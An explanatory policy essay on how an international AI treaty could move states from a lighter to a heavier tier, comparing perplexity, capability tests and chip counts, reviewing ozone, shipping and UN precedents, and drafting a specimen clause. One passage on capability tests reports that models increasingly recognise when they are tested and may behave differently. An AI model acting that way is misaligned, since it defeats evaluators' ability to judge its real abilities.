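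At each point in the text, the tester records the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next. Averaging −log *p* over the text gives the log-perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

OpenAI's figures come from a collection of its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. As the scores fell, the probability the models gave to a typical correct token rose from roughly 37% to 40% to 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

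Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A treaty could also use perplexity as a threshold for states, though Pachocki did not propose this. One clear advantage over compute is that a developer that finds a more efficient way to pretrain its models will get a better perplexity score even if it uses no more chips.

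Much of the early criticism was about comparing scores between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,200 scores 0.75 and seems to have reached the level where the mathematical breakthroughs began. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are right, because one can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test set.

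Perplexity also covers only pretraining, which is harder to fix. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and can add a great deal of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A graduation rule based on perplexity would have recorded almost no progress at OpenAI while it developed reasoning models.

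Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss "an excellent research tool" and offered to work on shared measures. But he noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

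Larsen and colleagues object that developers could game perplexity. For example, a very capable model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. Auditors would catch that at once, but they might miss a developer that trained its model on data chosen to worsen its score, or one that switched to a training objective other than predicting the next token, which might not even count as cheating. Perplexity can also mislead without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that it doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because it also depends on how confident they are.

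The two companies disagree less than the headlines made it seem. Pachocki's post had already listed problems with the proposal, including the difficulty of comparing companies and its neglect of later training. Kaplan was discussing what a complete system would need to add. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even a simple version if an independent body judged compliance, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI development.

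Using perplexity to sort states, though, raises a problem that doesn't arise among cooperating companies. Auditors might have to read a developer's training code and data to check its perplexity, and a state in the lighter tier would have no duty to let them in. They might therefore need the access that comes with the heavier tier to determine whether a state belonged there. Perplexity would be more useful for supervising states that have already graduated.

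### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what most AI treaties would be meant to prevent. Testers might ask a model to break into a simulated computer network, or they might compare how well novices plan a biological experiment with and without the model's help. Developers, specialist groups such as METR, and government institutes in Britain and the United States run these tests.

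A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't ask in the right way. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, though it hadn't established that the model would. A company can act on that uncertainty, but a government facing inspections would say that nobody had proved anything. The treaty would have to specify which tier a state belongs in when the tests are inconclusive.

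Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. Pachocki expects this to increase and the methods auditors now rely on most to decline. A model that behaves differently when tested could make a state look less capable than it is, even if its government is honest.

Timing is another weakness, because nobody can test a model until it exists. If a state graduated only after one of its models failed a test, it would start setting up inspections when it already had the dangerous model. Tests would be more useful for deciding what a state must do with a particular model and for keeping the compute threshold up to date. If testers found that models trained with 10^25 FLOP had an ability that once required 10^26, the treaty body would have a reason, which any member could check, to lower the threshold.

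### Whose capability counts?

National income belongs to one country by definition, but an AI model can be connected to several. A company based in one state might train a model in a data centre in another, using chips rented from a firm in a third. Existing rules differ on which state matters. The EU act applies mostly according to where a model is sold, so an American company that sells a model in Europe has duties there wherever it trained the model. The diffusion rule's limits depended on both where the chips were and where their owner had its headquarters. An approved company from the top tier could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 there, more than that country's own allocation.

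Even the company's nationality can be unclear. Epoch AI's data table sorts models by the country of the organisation that made them. The entry for Gemini 3 Pro includes the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, although its parent company is American. Britain might graduate because of DeepMind alone under a rule based only on headquarters, but might stay in the lighter tier under one based only on ultimate ownership, despite having one of the world's leading laboratories in London.

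A treaty can use different answers for different duties. The state that hosts a data centre can admit inspectors and cut off its power, so chips should count toward the host's tier. The developer's home state can order it to test a model or stop a training run, so the model should count toward that state's tier. The parent company's home state could share the duty to supervise the model. Two states would sometimes graduate because of one model, but this does no harm unless the treaty also adds up national totals. The rule would also stop a company from escaping supervision by building abroad, as long as one of the states involved was a party to the treaty.

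Open-weight models are harder to account for, because a state can download one without using any training compute. If a treaty counted every model a state could run, a single powerful release would immediately move almost every state into the heavier tier, and the tiers would no longer distinguish between states. If it ignored open-weight models, a state could run thousands of copies of a frontier model and keep its lighter obligations. Chips are a better criterion, since they limit how many copies a state can run and how much it can retrain them. The duty to test a model before release has to fall on the state where the developer is based, because nobody can recall the weights afterward.

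If a state modifies a downloaded model enough, the result may count as a new model. California's law adds the compute used for later changes to the compute used for the original training. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the changes used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so a treaty meant to address misuse couldn't rely on a compute test alone.

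A state could also be far ahead in one field and ordinary in the rest. Evo 2, which the American Arc Institute released in February 2025, is a model trained on DNA. Its training took around 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold but about 20 times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, to make misuse harder. A state that built a similar model without that precaution might not appear in any general ranking. A lower threshold for biology could bring that state under biological safeguards alone, much as the EU withdrew preferences for Indian machinery while keeping them for clothing. The treaty would need to list such fields in advance and add others as they became dangerous.

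## How quickly would an AI graduation rule have to act?

An AI graduation rule would have to work within months, whereas most existing rules take years. However well a treaty measured chips or models, it would fail if a state's new duties took effect long after the state had trained its first dangerous model. Four stages make up the delay:

*total delay = reporting lag + confirmation period + decision time + transition period*

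### How long the existing rules take

The table shows the delay for a country that crosses a threshold and stays above it, counted from the end of its first year above the threshold. Where a rule needs three years of data, only the last year's reporting lag adds to the total, because statisticians finish the earlier years' figures in the meantime.

| Rule | Reporting lag | Confirmation period | Decision time | Transition period | Total |
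|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone threshold | 9 months | None | About 2 months | None | About 11 months |
| OECD aid list | 6 months | 2 more years | Up to 2 years' wait for a review | Not counted | 2½ to 4½ years |
| EU preferences, income rule | 6 months | 2 more years | Runs during the transition | 18 months | 4 years |
| UN list of least developed countries | Over 1 year | 3 years | About 9 months | 3 years | About 8 years |

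The ozone threshold worked more slowly in practice than its text implied. It never moved an unwilling country to heavier obligations, and the parties took more than 22 months to move Malta and Bahrain to lighter ones. The standard procedure for leaving the least developed country (LDC) category allows six years for confirmation and transition, but old data and UN meetings add about two more. Extensions add further time, and Bangladesh will leave the category more than 11 years after UN experts first found that it qualified to leave.

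Some of this delay is useful, because incomes can fall again and firms that lose a tariff preference need time to adjust. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on applying a generalised scheme of tariff preferences* (2026) justifies its two-year delay after a trade agreement as giving "time for an orderly adaptation".

A confirmation period would be less useful in an AI treaty, because a bad harvest doesn't reduce a state's stock of chips or undo the training of its models. The treaty could drop this stage and let a state correct errors afterward. The transition period is harder to cut, because governments need time to pass laws and negotiate inspections. The NPT allows 18 months from the start of talks on a safeguards agreement until the agreement enters into force, but North Korea's entered into force more than six years after it joined the treaty.

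### How fast AI is changing

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. *Epoch AI*, a summary of the group's findings, gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold a year in 2023.

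Progress in what models can do is harder to express as a growth rate. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates a model by the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. The first estimate, in 2025, was that this length doubled every seven months, and later data pointed to faster growth.

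ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Drafters can therefore use the measure to judge how fast a rule needs to be, but it is too rough to settle which side of a threshold a state is on. The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

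Capability measures also become less reliable as models improve. In May 2026, METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks no longer tested the best models properly. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

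Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, show how quickly AI can improve. When Phan and colleagues introduced the exam in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but in 22 months models went from missing almost every question to answering most of them correctly. The confirmation period for leaving the LDC list is by itself longer than 22 months.

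States that don't train their own models can also advance by downloading open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before a given date a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a similar average lag for the first months of the year.

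The estimates for cybersecurity are mostly longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on a comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

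The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers prepare for the tests they can see. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 performed like an American model from December 2025 overall but like one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, where its lag was therefore smaller.

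### What a delay does to the numbers

A quantity that grows by a factor of *g* each year grows by a factor of *g* to the power *D* during a delay of *D* years. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold each year, so during a nine-month delay it grows by a factor of 5^0.75, or about 3.3.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | After 9 months | After 3 years | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
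| Income in a fast-growing economy | 1.06 | 1.04 times | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 2 times | 16 times | 24,000 times |
| Frontier training compute | 5 | 3.3 times | 125 times | 49 million times |

The first row shows why the UN can wait for Bangladesh. After 11 years of fast growth, a country that was poor when it qualified is about twice as rich, but still not very rich. After the same delay under an AI treaty, the models that worried the drafters would be long obsolete.

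Growth may not stay constant, and the last figure in the table is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training is growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $97 trillion in 11 years, which is most of the world's annual output. Epoch AI also notes that the leading companies may hold a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years. Their growth could then slow, because it would depend more on how fast the whole industry can make chips. But growth can also speed up, as it did on the capability index when reasoning models arrived.

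Such forecasting errors matter less when the delay is short. Over nine months, fourfold yearly growth multiplies compute by 2.8 and sixfold growth by 3.8, so drafters know roughly what to expect. Over 11 years, the same two rates multiply compute by 4 million and 363 million.

Drafters could also work backward from the growth they can tolerate. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months, so drafters who could tolerate no more than a tenfold increase would have to fit all four stages into 17 months. The 18 months that the NPT allows for a safeguards agreement would use up all of that time. Averaging, which the UN and the EU use to smooth their data, would also take up some of that time, because at that growth rate a three-year average is only about 41% of the latest year's figure.

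A total delay of nine months is possible on paper. States could report every quarter and file one month later, so up to four months would pass between a change and the report. Checking the figures and making the decision could take a month each, leaving three months for the transition. Three months is very little time to negotiate inspections from scratch, so the state would have to do most of that work beforehand.

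### A fixed line or one that moves?

A threshold can stay at a fixed amount of compute or move with the frontier. Suppose that in January 2027 the largest training run in an invented state, Ruritania, uses 10^25 FLOP, the largest in the world uses 10^27 FLOP, and both figures grow fivefold a year. The fixed threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The moving threshold is one tenth of the world's largest run, so it also starts at 10^26 FLOP.

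| January | Largest run anywhere | Ruritania's largest run | Moving line | Tier under the fixed line | Tier under the moving line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^26 | Lighter | Lighter |
| 2028 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | Lighter | Lighter |
| 2029 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | Heavier | Lighter |
| 2030 | 1.25 × 10^29 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^28 | Heavier | Lighter |

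The table ignores the delay between a state crossing the threshold and its new duties starting. Ruritania crosses the fixed threshold around June 2028. If the rule takes nine months to act, the new duties start in March 2029, when Ruritania's largest run is 3.3 times the threshold. If it takes three years, they start in June 2031, when the largest run is 125 times the threshold.

Under the fixed line, most states that train models eventually reach the top tier. A state a hundred times further behind than Ruritania would cross less than three years later if it grew at the same rate. Crossing also gets cheaper, because a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, according to Epoch AI. Hardware that costs $100 million in 2027 would cost about $14 million in 2032 and $2 million in 2037. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports that the EU's new preference law will run from 2027 to 2036. Over a period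 that long, a compute threshold that at first covered a few powerful states might come to cover any state with a well-funded university.

A fixed line based on what models can do would fill the top tier even faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year.

The moving line keeps the top tier small, but Ruritania never enters it. By January 2030, Ruritania is doing larger training runs than anyone could in January 2027, and with better methods its models would probably be more capable too. If the best models of 2027 justified inspections, Ruritania could now build equally capable models without being inspected.

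A moving line can also let states out too soon. A state whose largest run is one fifth of the world's largest would fall to one tenth in just over five months if it trained nothing bigger. It could then ask to return to the lighter tier while still holding the model that put it in the heavier one. Setting the line also requires knowing the size of the world's largest run, which its developer may keep secret.

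Whether a fixed or a relative line is better depends on the danger. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it hardly matters that newer models are much better, so a fixed line makes sense. In cybersecurity, a state's position relative to others matters more, because defenders with better models may find and fix the same flaws first.

A treaty could use both lines for different duties. A state that crossed the fixed line could have to test its models and protect them from theft, while the moving line could determine which states get the most intrusive and expensive inspections. Ruritania would then have to test and protect its models from 2029, but would face those inspections only if it started catching up with the leaders. Negotiators would have to agree on two lines, and they would still have to lower the fixed one as developers learned to do more with less compute.

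### Acting before the model exists

A rule triggered by the start of a training run would usually take effect too late. Ruritania would need about 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP with 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a nine-month procedure that began with the run would finish seven months after the run ended. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If used for nothing else, it could complete such a run in about two days.

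Chip orders and construction give more warning. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, which is ample time for a nine-month rule. But Finke gives the example of a frontier data centre completed in around four months. A treaty that relied on construction would catch a typical project in time but could miss a rushed one, and a state in a hurry may be the one that most worries its neighbours. A state could also avoid giving any warning by using chips it already owns or renting them abroad.

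The main drawback of a chip trigger is false alarms. Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably isn't at frontier labs, so a large chip order is weak evidence that a state plans to train a frontier model. Suppose 30 states in the lighter tier each buy 50,000 chips, and three of them go on to train a model above the threshold. The trigger catches all three, but 27 of the 30 alarms are false. Raising the trigger to 200,000 chips would mean fewer alarms, but a state with 50,000 chips could then train its model in two months without setting off an alarm.

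A planned training run is much better evidence of what a state intends. But notice of a run, like the notice the EU requires, has to come from the developer, who can hide the run or understate its size. Even an honest notice can turn out to be wrong, because developers sometimes cancel runs or enlarge them halfway through.

The two triggers would work better together. A chip order could trigger only preparations, such as drafting an inspection agreement. Notice of a large run would bring the heavier duties into force at once, because the transition period would already be over. A false alarm would leave a state with some legal work and an agreement it didn't need, which is much easier to accept than foreign inspectors in its data centres. A government might still object to being singled out, so the trigger should be a number it can check for itself.

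Neither a chip order nor a planned training run would give warning of a state that downloads a dangerous model onto chips it already has. In that case, the best warning is a closed model that shows the same ability first. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind within five months. A nine-month procedure that began with Anthropic's announcement would still have had about four months left.

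## Who would decide that a state has moved up, and by what procedure?

A graduation rule can't take effect within months if states must ratify each change. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) asks whether companies, governments or an independent body should monitor limits on AI, and expects any standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two. Governments often take more than two years to ratify one amendment. States avoid this delay under the ozone treaty, the shipping conventions and the UN budget because they agreed in advance to be bound by certain later decisions.

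### Changing duties without ratifying them again

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can change its controls by amendment or by adjustment. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers, and it binds every party. Under Article 2(9), in the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI, the parties must have six months' notice of a proposed adjustment and must try to reach consensus before adopting it, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote. An adopted adjustment normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

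Originally, the countries voting in favor also had to account for at least half of all consumption, which gave the largest users great power to block a change. The parties replaced this condition in a 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The vote now needs a majority of the Article 5 parties and a majority of the others, so neither tier can impose a schedule on the other.

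The London meeting that adopted this amendment also made the first adjustments. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months after the meeting, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*. The amendment did not take effect until August 1992, and then applied only to countries that had ratified it. The parties made adjustments at four more meetings in the 1990s. In 2007 they used the procedure to bring forward the end of HCFC use in Article 5 parties from 2040 to 2030, which gave a whole tier heavier duties without new ratification.

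The decision to adjust is still political. The parties have always acted by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large country would obey an adjustment it had voted against. The procedure can change schedules but not which tier a state belongs to, so the United States could not have used it to reclassify China.

Shipping treaties go further and treat silence as consent. The IMO, the UN's shipping agency, introduced this "tacit acceptance" because waiting for two thirds of governments to accept each amendment had caused long delays. An amendment now takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object first. For most technical parts of SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety at sea, more than a third of governments must object within two years to stop an amendment, according to Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force*. Governments whose combined fleets make up at least half of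 the world's tonnage can also stop it.

The IMO's founding convention still requires two thirds of members to accept an amendment expressly. Members adopted one amendment in November 1991, and it took effect in December 2008, according to the United Nations treaty register. Another took from 1993 to 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. A third, from December 2021, had 11 of the 117 acceptances it needed by January 2025, according to PortNews (2025). The comparison exaggerates the benefit of tacit acceptance, because the 2021 amendment concerns matters such as the size of the IMO's council, which few governments are in a hurry to change. But it also suggests that much of the delay comes from inattention, which doesn't hold up an amendment under tacit acceptance.

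Tacit acceptance is less useful when states strongly oppose a change. Under a clause reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, an amendment takes effect after 15 months unless a third of governments object within 12, but a government that objects isn't bound. A graduation rule couldn't let objectors opt out, because the state moving up would be the most likely to object. Tacit acceptance is therefore better suited to changing a threshold than to moving a particular state across it. An AI version of the tonnage test would also be risky, since a country with more than half of the world's AI computing power could block any change alone.

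### A formula that raised China's bill

The UN divides its costs among members by a formula that it updates every three years. An expert body, the Committee on Contributions, prepares each member's share, and a UN resolution requires it to use only "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". The formula starts with national income, averaged over three and six years, and gives reductions for debt and low income per person, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*.

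For peacekeeping, the UN adjusts these shares by sorting members into ten levels. The five permanent members of the Security Council are in the top level and pay for the discounts given to poorer members. The least developed countries have their own level, with the largest discount. The UN sorts most other members by income per person. The aim, according to a UN resolution, is "automatic, predictable movement between categories".

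China's share has risen quickly under this system. The United Nations' *Peacekeeping Assessments* for the force in Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, put it at 18.7% until the end of 2024. The United Nations assessment for the following period put it at 23.8% from 1 January 2025, which raised China's bill for the same service by 27%. China still considers itself a developing country, but the formula doesn't depend on whether it is one. There was also no threshold that China could stay below to avoid the increase.

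The choice of formula is still political. The General Assembly sets the criteria and adopts the results, and it caps any member's share of the regular budget at 22%, which benefits only the United States. The permanent members are in the top level because of their status, whatever their income. The committee also uses some judgment. For the 2025–2027 shares, it replaced market exchange rates with adjusted ones for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela, according to a United Nations report.

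The United Nations has used the same method for nine consecutive three-year periods, starting in 2001. But the formula only determines what a state owes and can't ensure that the state pays. The United States owes about 26% of the peacekeeping budget, but in recent years it has paid no more than 25%, the limit in American law.

### What the AI proposals say

No published proposal for an AI treaty is known to have a rule for moving a state from a lighter tier to a heavier one, but several have procedures for changing the thresholds that apply to models.

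The most detailed draft is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work toward AI that far surpasses humans. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the main purpose as reducing the risk of human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China.

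The head of the technical body could change these thresholds at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and each Council member would have a veto. This procedure is fast enough for AI, but it makes the old threshold the default. If the technical body found that 10^23 FLOP was now dangerous, either Washington or Beijing could restore the limit of 10^24 a month later by withholding its approval.

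Parties outside the Council could recommend amendments but would have little other say, because an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. The draft therefore avoids asking every party to consent again by giving the power to two governments, whereas the Montreal Protocol divides it between tiers. The Council could admit new members "as appropriate and necessary", but no criterion would entitle a state to join. The limits on training are the same for every party, so the treaty has no lighter tier to graduate from.

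*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Their thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and according to many of the proposals, better algorithms would make revisions necessary. Under one proposal, the parties would review the threshold in Geneva at least once a year. Two researchers who studied thresholds thought revisions might be needed every couple of months. Another plan in the review comes closer to sorting states. An international organisation would certify that a country's rules met common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. But a country's status would depend on how well it regulated AI, not on what it could build.

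Most of the recent work is about enforcement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training above a critical threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists 34 kinds of measure, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection. None of the 34 would change a state's tier, though the comparison leaves out institutional design. Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training. The parties would have to agree to those conditions, because Finke worries that an organisation acting alone could make them too lax or too strict.

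### A specimen clause

The clause below combines parts of these precedents. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are illustrative. It counts chips in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one H100.

1. A Technical Office estimates each party's AI chips every quarter from the party's own report, chip sellers' records and other evidence. It publishes the totals and the method.
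2. A party with 25,000 H100-equivalents installed or on order has six months to prepare for the heavier tier. If it isn't ready by then, a standard inspection agreement in the treaty's annex applies.
3. A party enters the heavier tier when it has 50,000 H100-equivalents installed, or when a developer based there gives notice of a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP. Every party must require such notice by law.
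4. If a party withholds data, the Office presumes that it has crossed the entry line, unless sellers' records indicate fewer than 5,000 chips.
5. The Office's finding takes effect after 14 days. The party then has another 14 days to appeal to an independent panel, which must rule within 45 days. The finding stays in effect during the appeal.
6. From the effective date, the party registers its chips, protects its models from theft and allows no new run of 10^26 FLOP or more until inspectors are in place. Inspectors arrive after 60 days. The remaining duties, such as a full account of older chips, start after six months.
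7. A party returns to the lighter tier after four consecutive quarters below 25,000 H100-equivalents. Duties that attach to models its developers have already trained continue.
8. From the effective date, the party votes on the heavier tier's rules. A common fund pays for inspections in poorer countries.
9. The Office may propose new lines. They take effect after 60 days unless a majority of the parties in either tier objects.

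The Office decides whether a state has moved up, and the panel can correct its mistakes. Governments only set the thresholds. The UN divides the work between its expert committee and the General Assembly in roughly the same way, except that under the AI treaty governments don't vote on the results.

The Office would count chips because it could do so with existing methods. Other proposals rely on devices such as meters built into chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these are not yet good enough for this purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but that the large sites it had located held only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, so a state could perhaps escape notice by splitting 50,000 chips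 among six smaller buildings. Sellers' records are therefore more important than satellite images. A low threshold would be much harder to enforce this way. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is less than 1/600 of the size satellites can reliably detect.

Under the presumption about missing data, a state gains nothing by not reporting. This reverses the Montreal Protocol's leniency toward developing countries with incomplete data. The exception for states with fewer than 5,000 chips protects countries that merely miss a deadline.

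The order in which the duties take effect depends partly on whether a successful appeal could undo them. A state that wins its appeal can stop registering its chips and go ahead with a delayed training run. Inspections don't start until the appeal is over, because what inspectors learn can't be taken back. The panel considers only whether the count is right and whether the chips or the developer belong to that state. A government can't appeal on the grounds that its banks are failing or its intentions are peaceful.

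The entry line is twice the exit line, so replacing a few old machines won't move a state back and forth between tiers. The vote gives a graduating state something in return for its new duties and lets the states carrying those duties help decide how inspectors work. The rule for changing the lines combines tacit acceptance with the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities. If only the United States and China were in the heavier tier, a majority to block a change would have to include both.

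### One state's path through the clause

Suppose an invented state, Graustark, has 20,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 and one ambitious AI company.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2027 | The company orders 40,000 more H100-equivalents |
| 31 October 2027 | Graustark includes the order in its quarterly report |
| 30 November 2027 | The Office gives Graustark six months to prepare |
| 1 March 2028 | All 60,000 are installed and running |
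| 30 April 2028 | Graustark reports 45,000 and refuses to discuss 15,000 at a defence ministry site |
| 31 May 2028 | The Office compares this with sellers' records and presumes that Graustark has crossed the line |
| 14 June 2028 | Graustark enters the heavier tier and the urgent duties start |
| 28 June 2028 | Graustark appeals, arguing that the 15,000 chips only forecast the weather |
| 12 August 2028 | The panel rejects the appeal, because the clause counts chips whatever their use |
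| 13 August 2028 | Inspectors arrive, and the company starts a run of 10^26 FLOP that it had planned for 1 August |
| 30 September 2028 | The run ends |
| 14 December 2028 | The remaining duties start |

The urgent duties start three and a half months after Graustark crosses the threshold, and inspectors arrive two months after that. Only the least urgent duties take more than nine months. The preparation stage makes this schedule possible, because by June 2028 Graustark either already has an inspection agreement or is covered by the standard one. The company loses 12 days to the appeal.

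But if the company had started its run secretly on 1 March, it would have finished on 18 April, before the quarterly report was due. Requiring sellers to report deliveries every week would help. Without weekly reports, the clause would depend on the company obeying the law that requires notice, or on someone reporting that it hadn't. The other members would then have a clear breach to respond to, but the model would already exist.

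If Graustark sold 40,000 of its chips in January 2030, it would be below the exit line at the end of each quarter that year and could return to the lighter tier in early 2031. Its company would still have to guard the 2028 model, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

### Would states accept it?

A government might object that foreign officials would be imposing duties its parliament had never approved. Legally, the parliament would have approved them by ratifying the treaty, which states the duties and the line in advance and leaves the Office only to count. This reply is good while the line stays at 50,000, but weaker if the line can fall to 10,000 because other governments stayed silent. The treaty could limit how far the line may move in a year, but the line might then fall behind the technology.

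Neither reply deals with military sites. States using the older procedures gave up some control over chemicals, ship equipment and budget contributions. Graustark's government might rather break the treaty than let foreigners into its defence ministry's data centre. Inspectors could measure the centre's electricity use from outside, but they couldn't rule out that it was training a model. Changing the treaty's wording won't solve this unless governments fear unsupervised AI more than exposing secrets.

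The Office could also fall under the influence of those it measures. Companies might try to game its conditions, and Finke warns that others might spend resources to keep limits in place after they are no longer needed. The Office would have to hire people who understand chips and AI training, many of whom would come from those companies and might want to return. Governments could apply pressure too, since under MIRI's draft the Council members would fund the budget and appoint the technical body's head.

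Publishing the totals and the method would make the chip count hard to falsify, because any member could compare the figures with its own companies' sales. The treaty could also fund the Office by a formula like the UN's and choose the appeal panel by lot. These protections would work less well when the Office proposes a new line, because it would have to judge how dangerous models of a given size are, partly from confidential tests that outsiders couldn't repeat. Either tier could limit the harm from a biased proposal by rejecting it, but that power wouldn't help if the Office failed to propose a line that was needed.

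A state that is moved up might withdraw. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 agreements. With 60,000 H100s, Graustark could complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP in four months, so the treaty should keep all duties in force during the notice period. Suppliers could also stop selling chips to a state that leaves, though this wouldn't deter one that doesn't need them.

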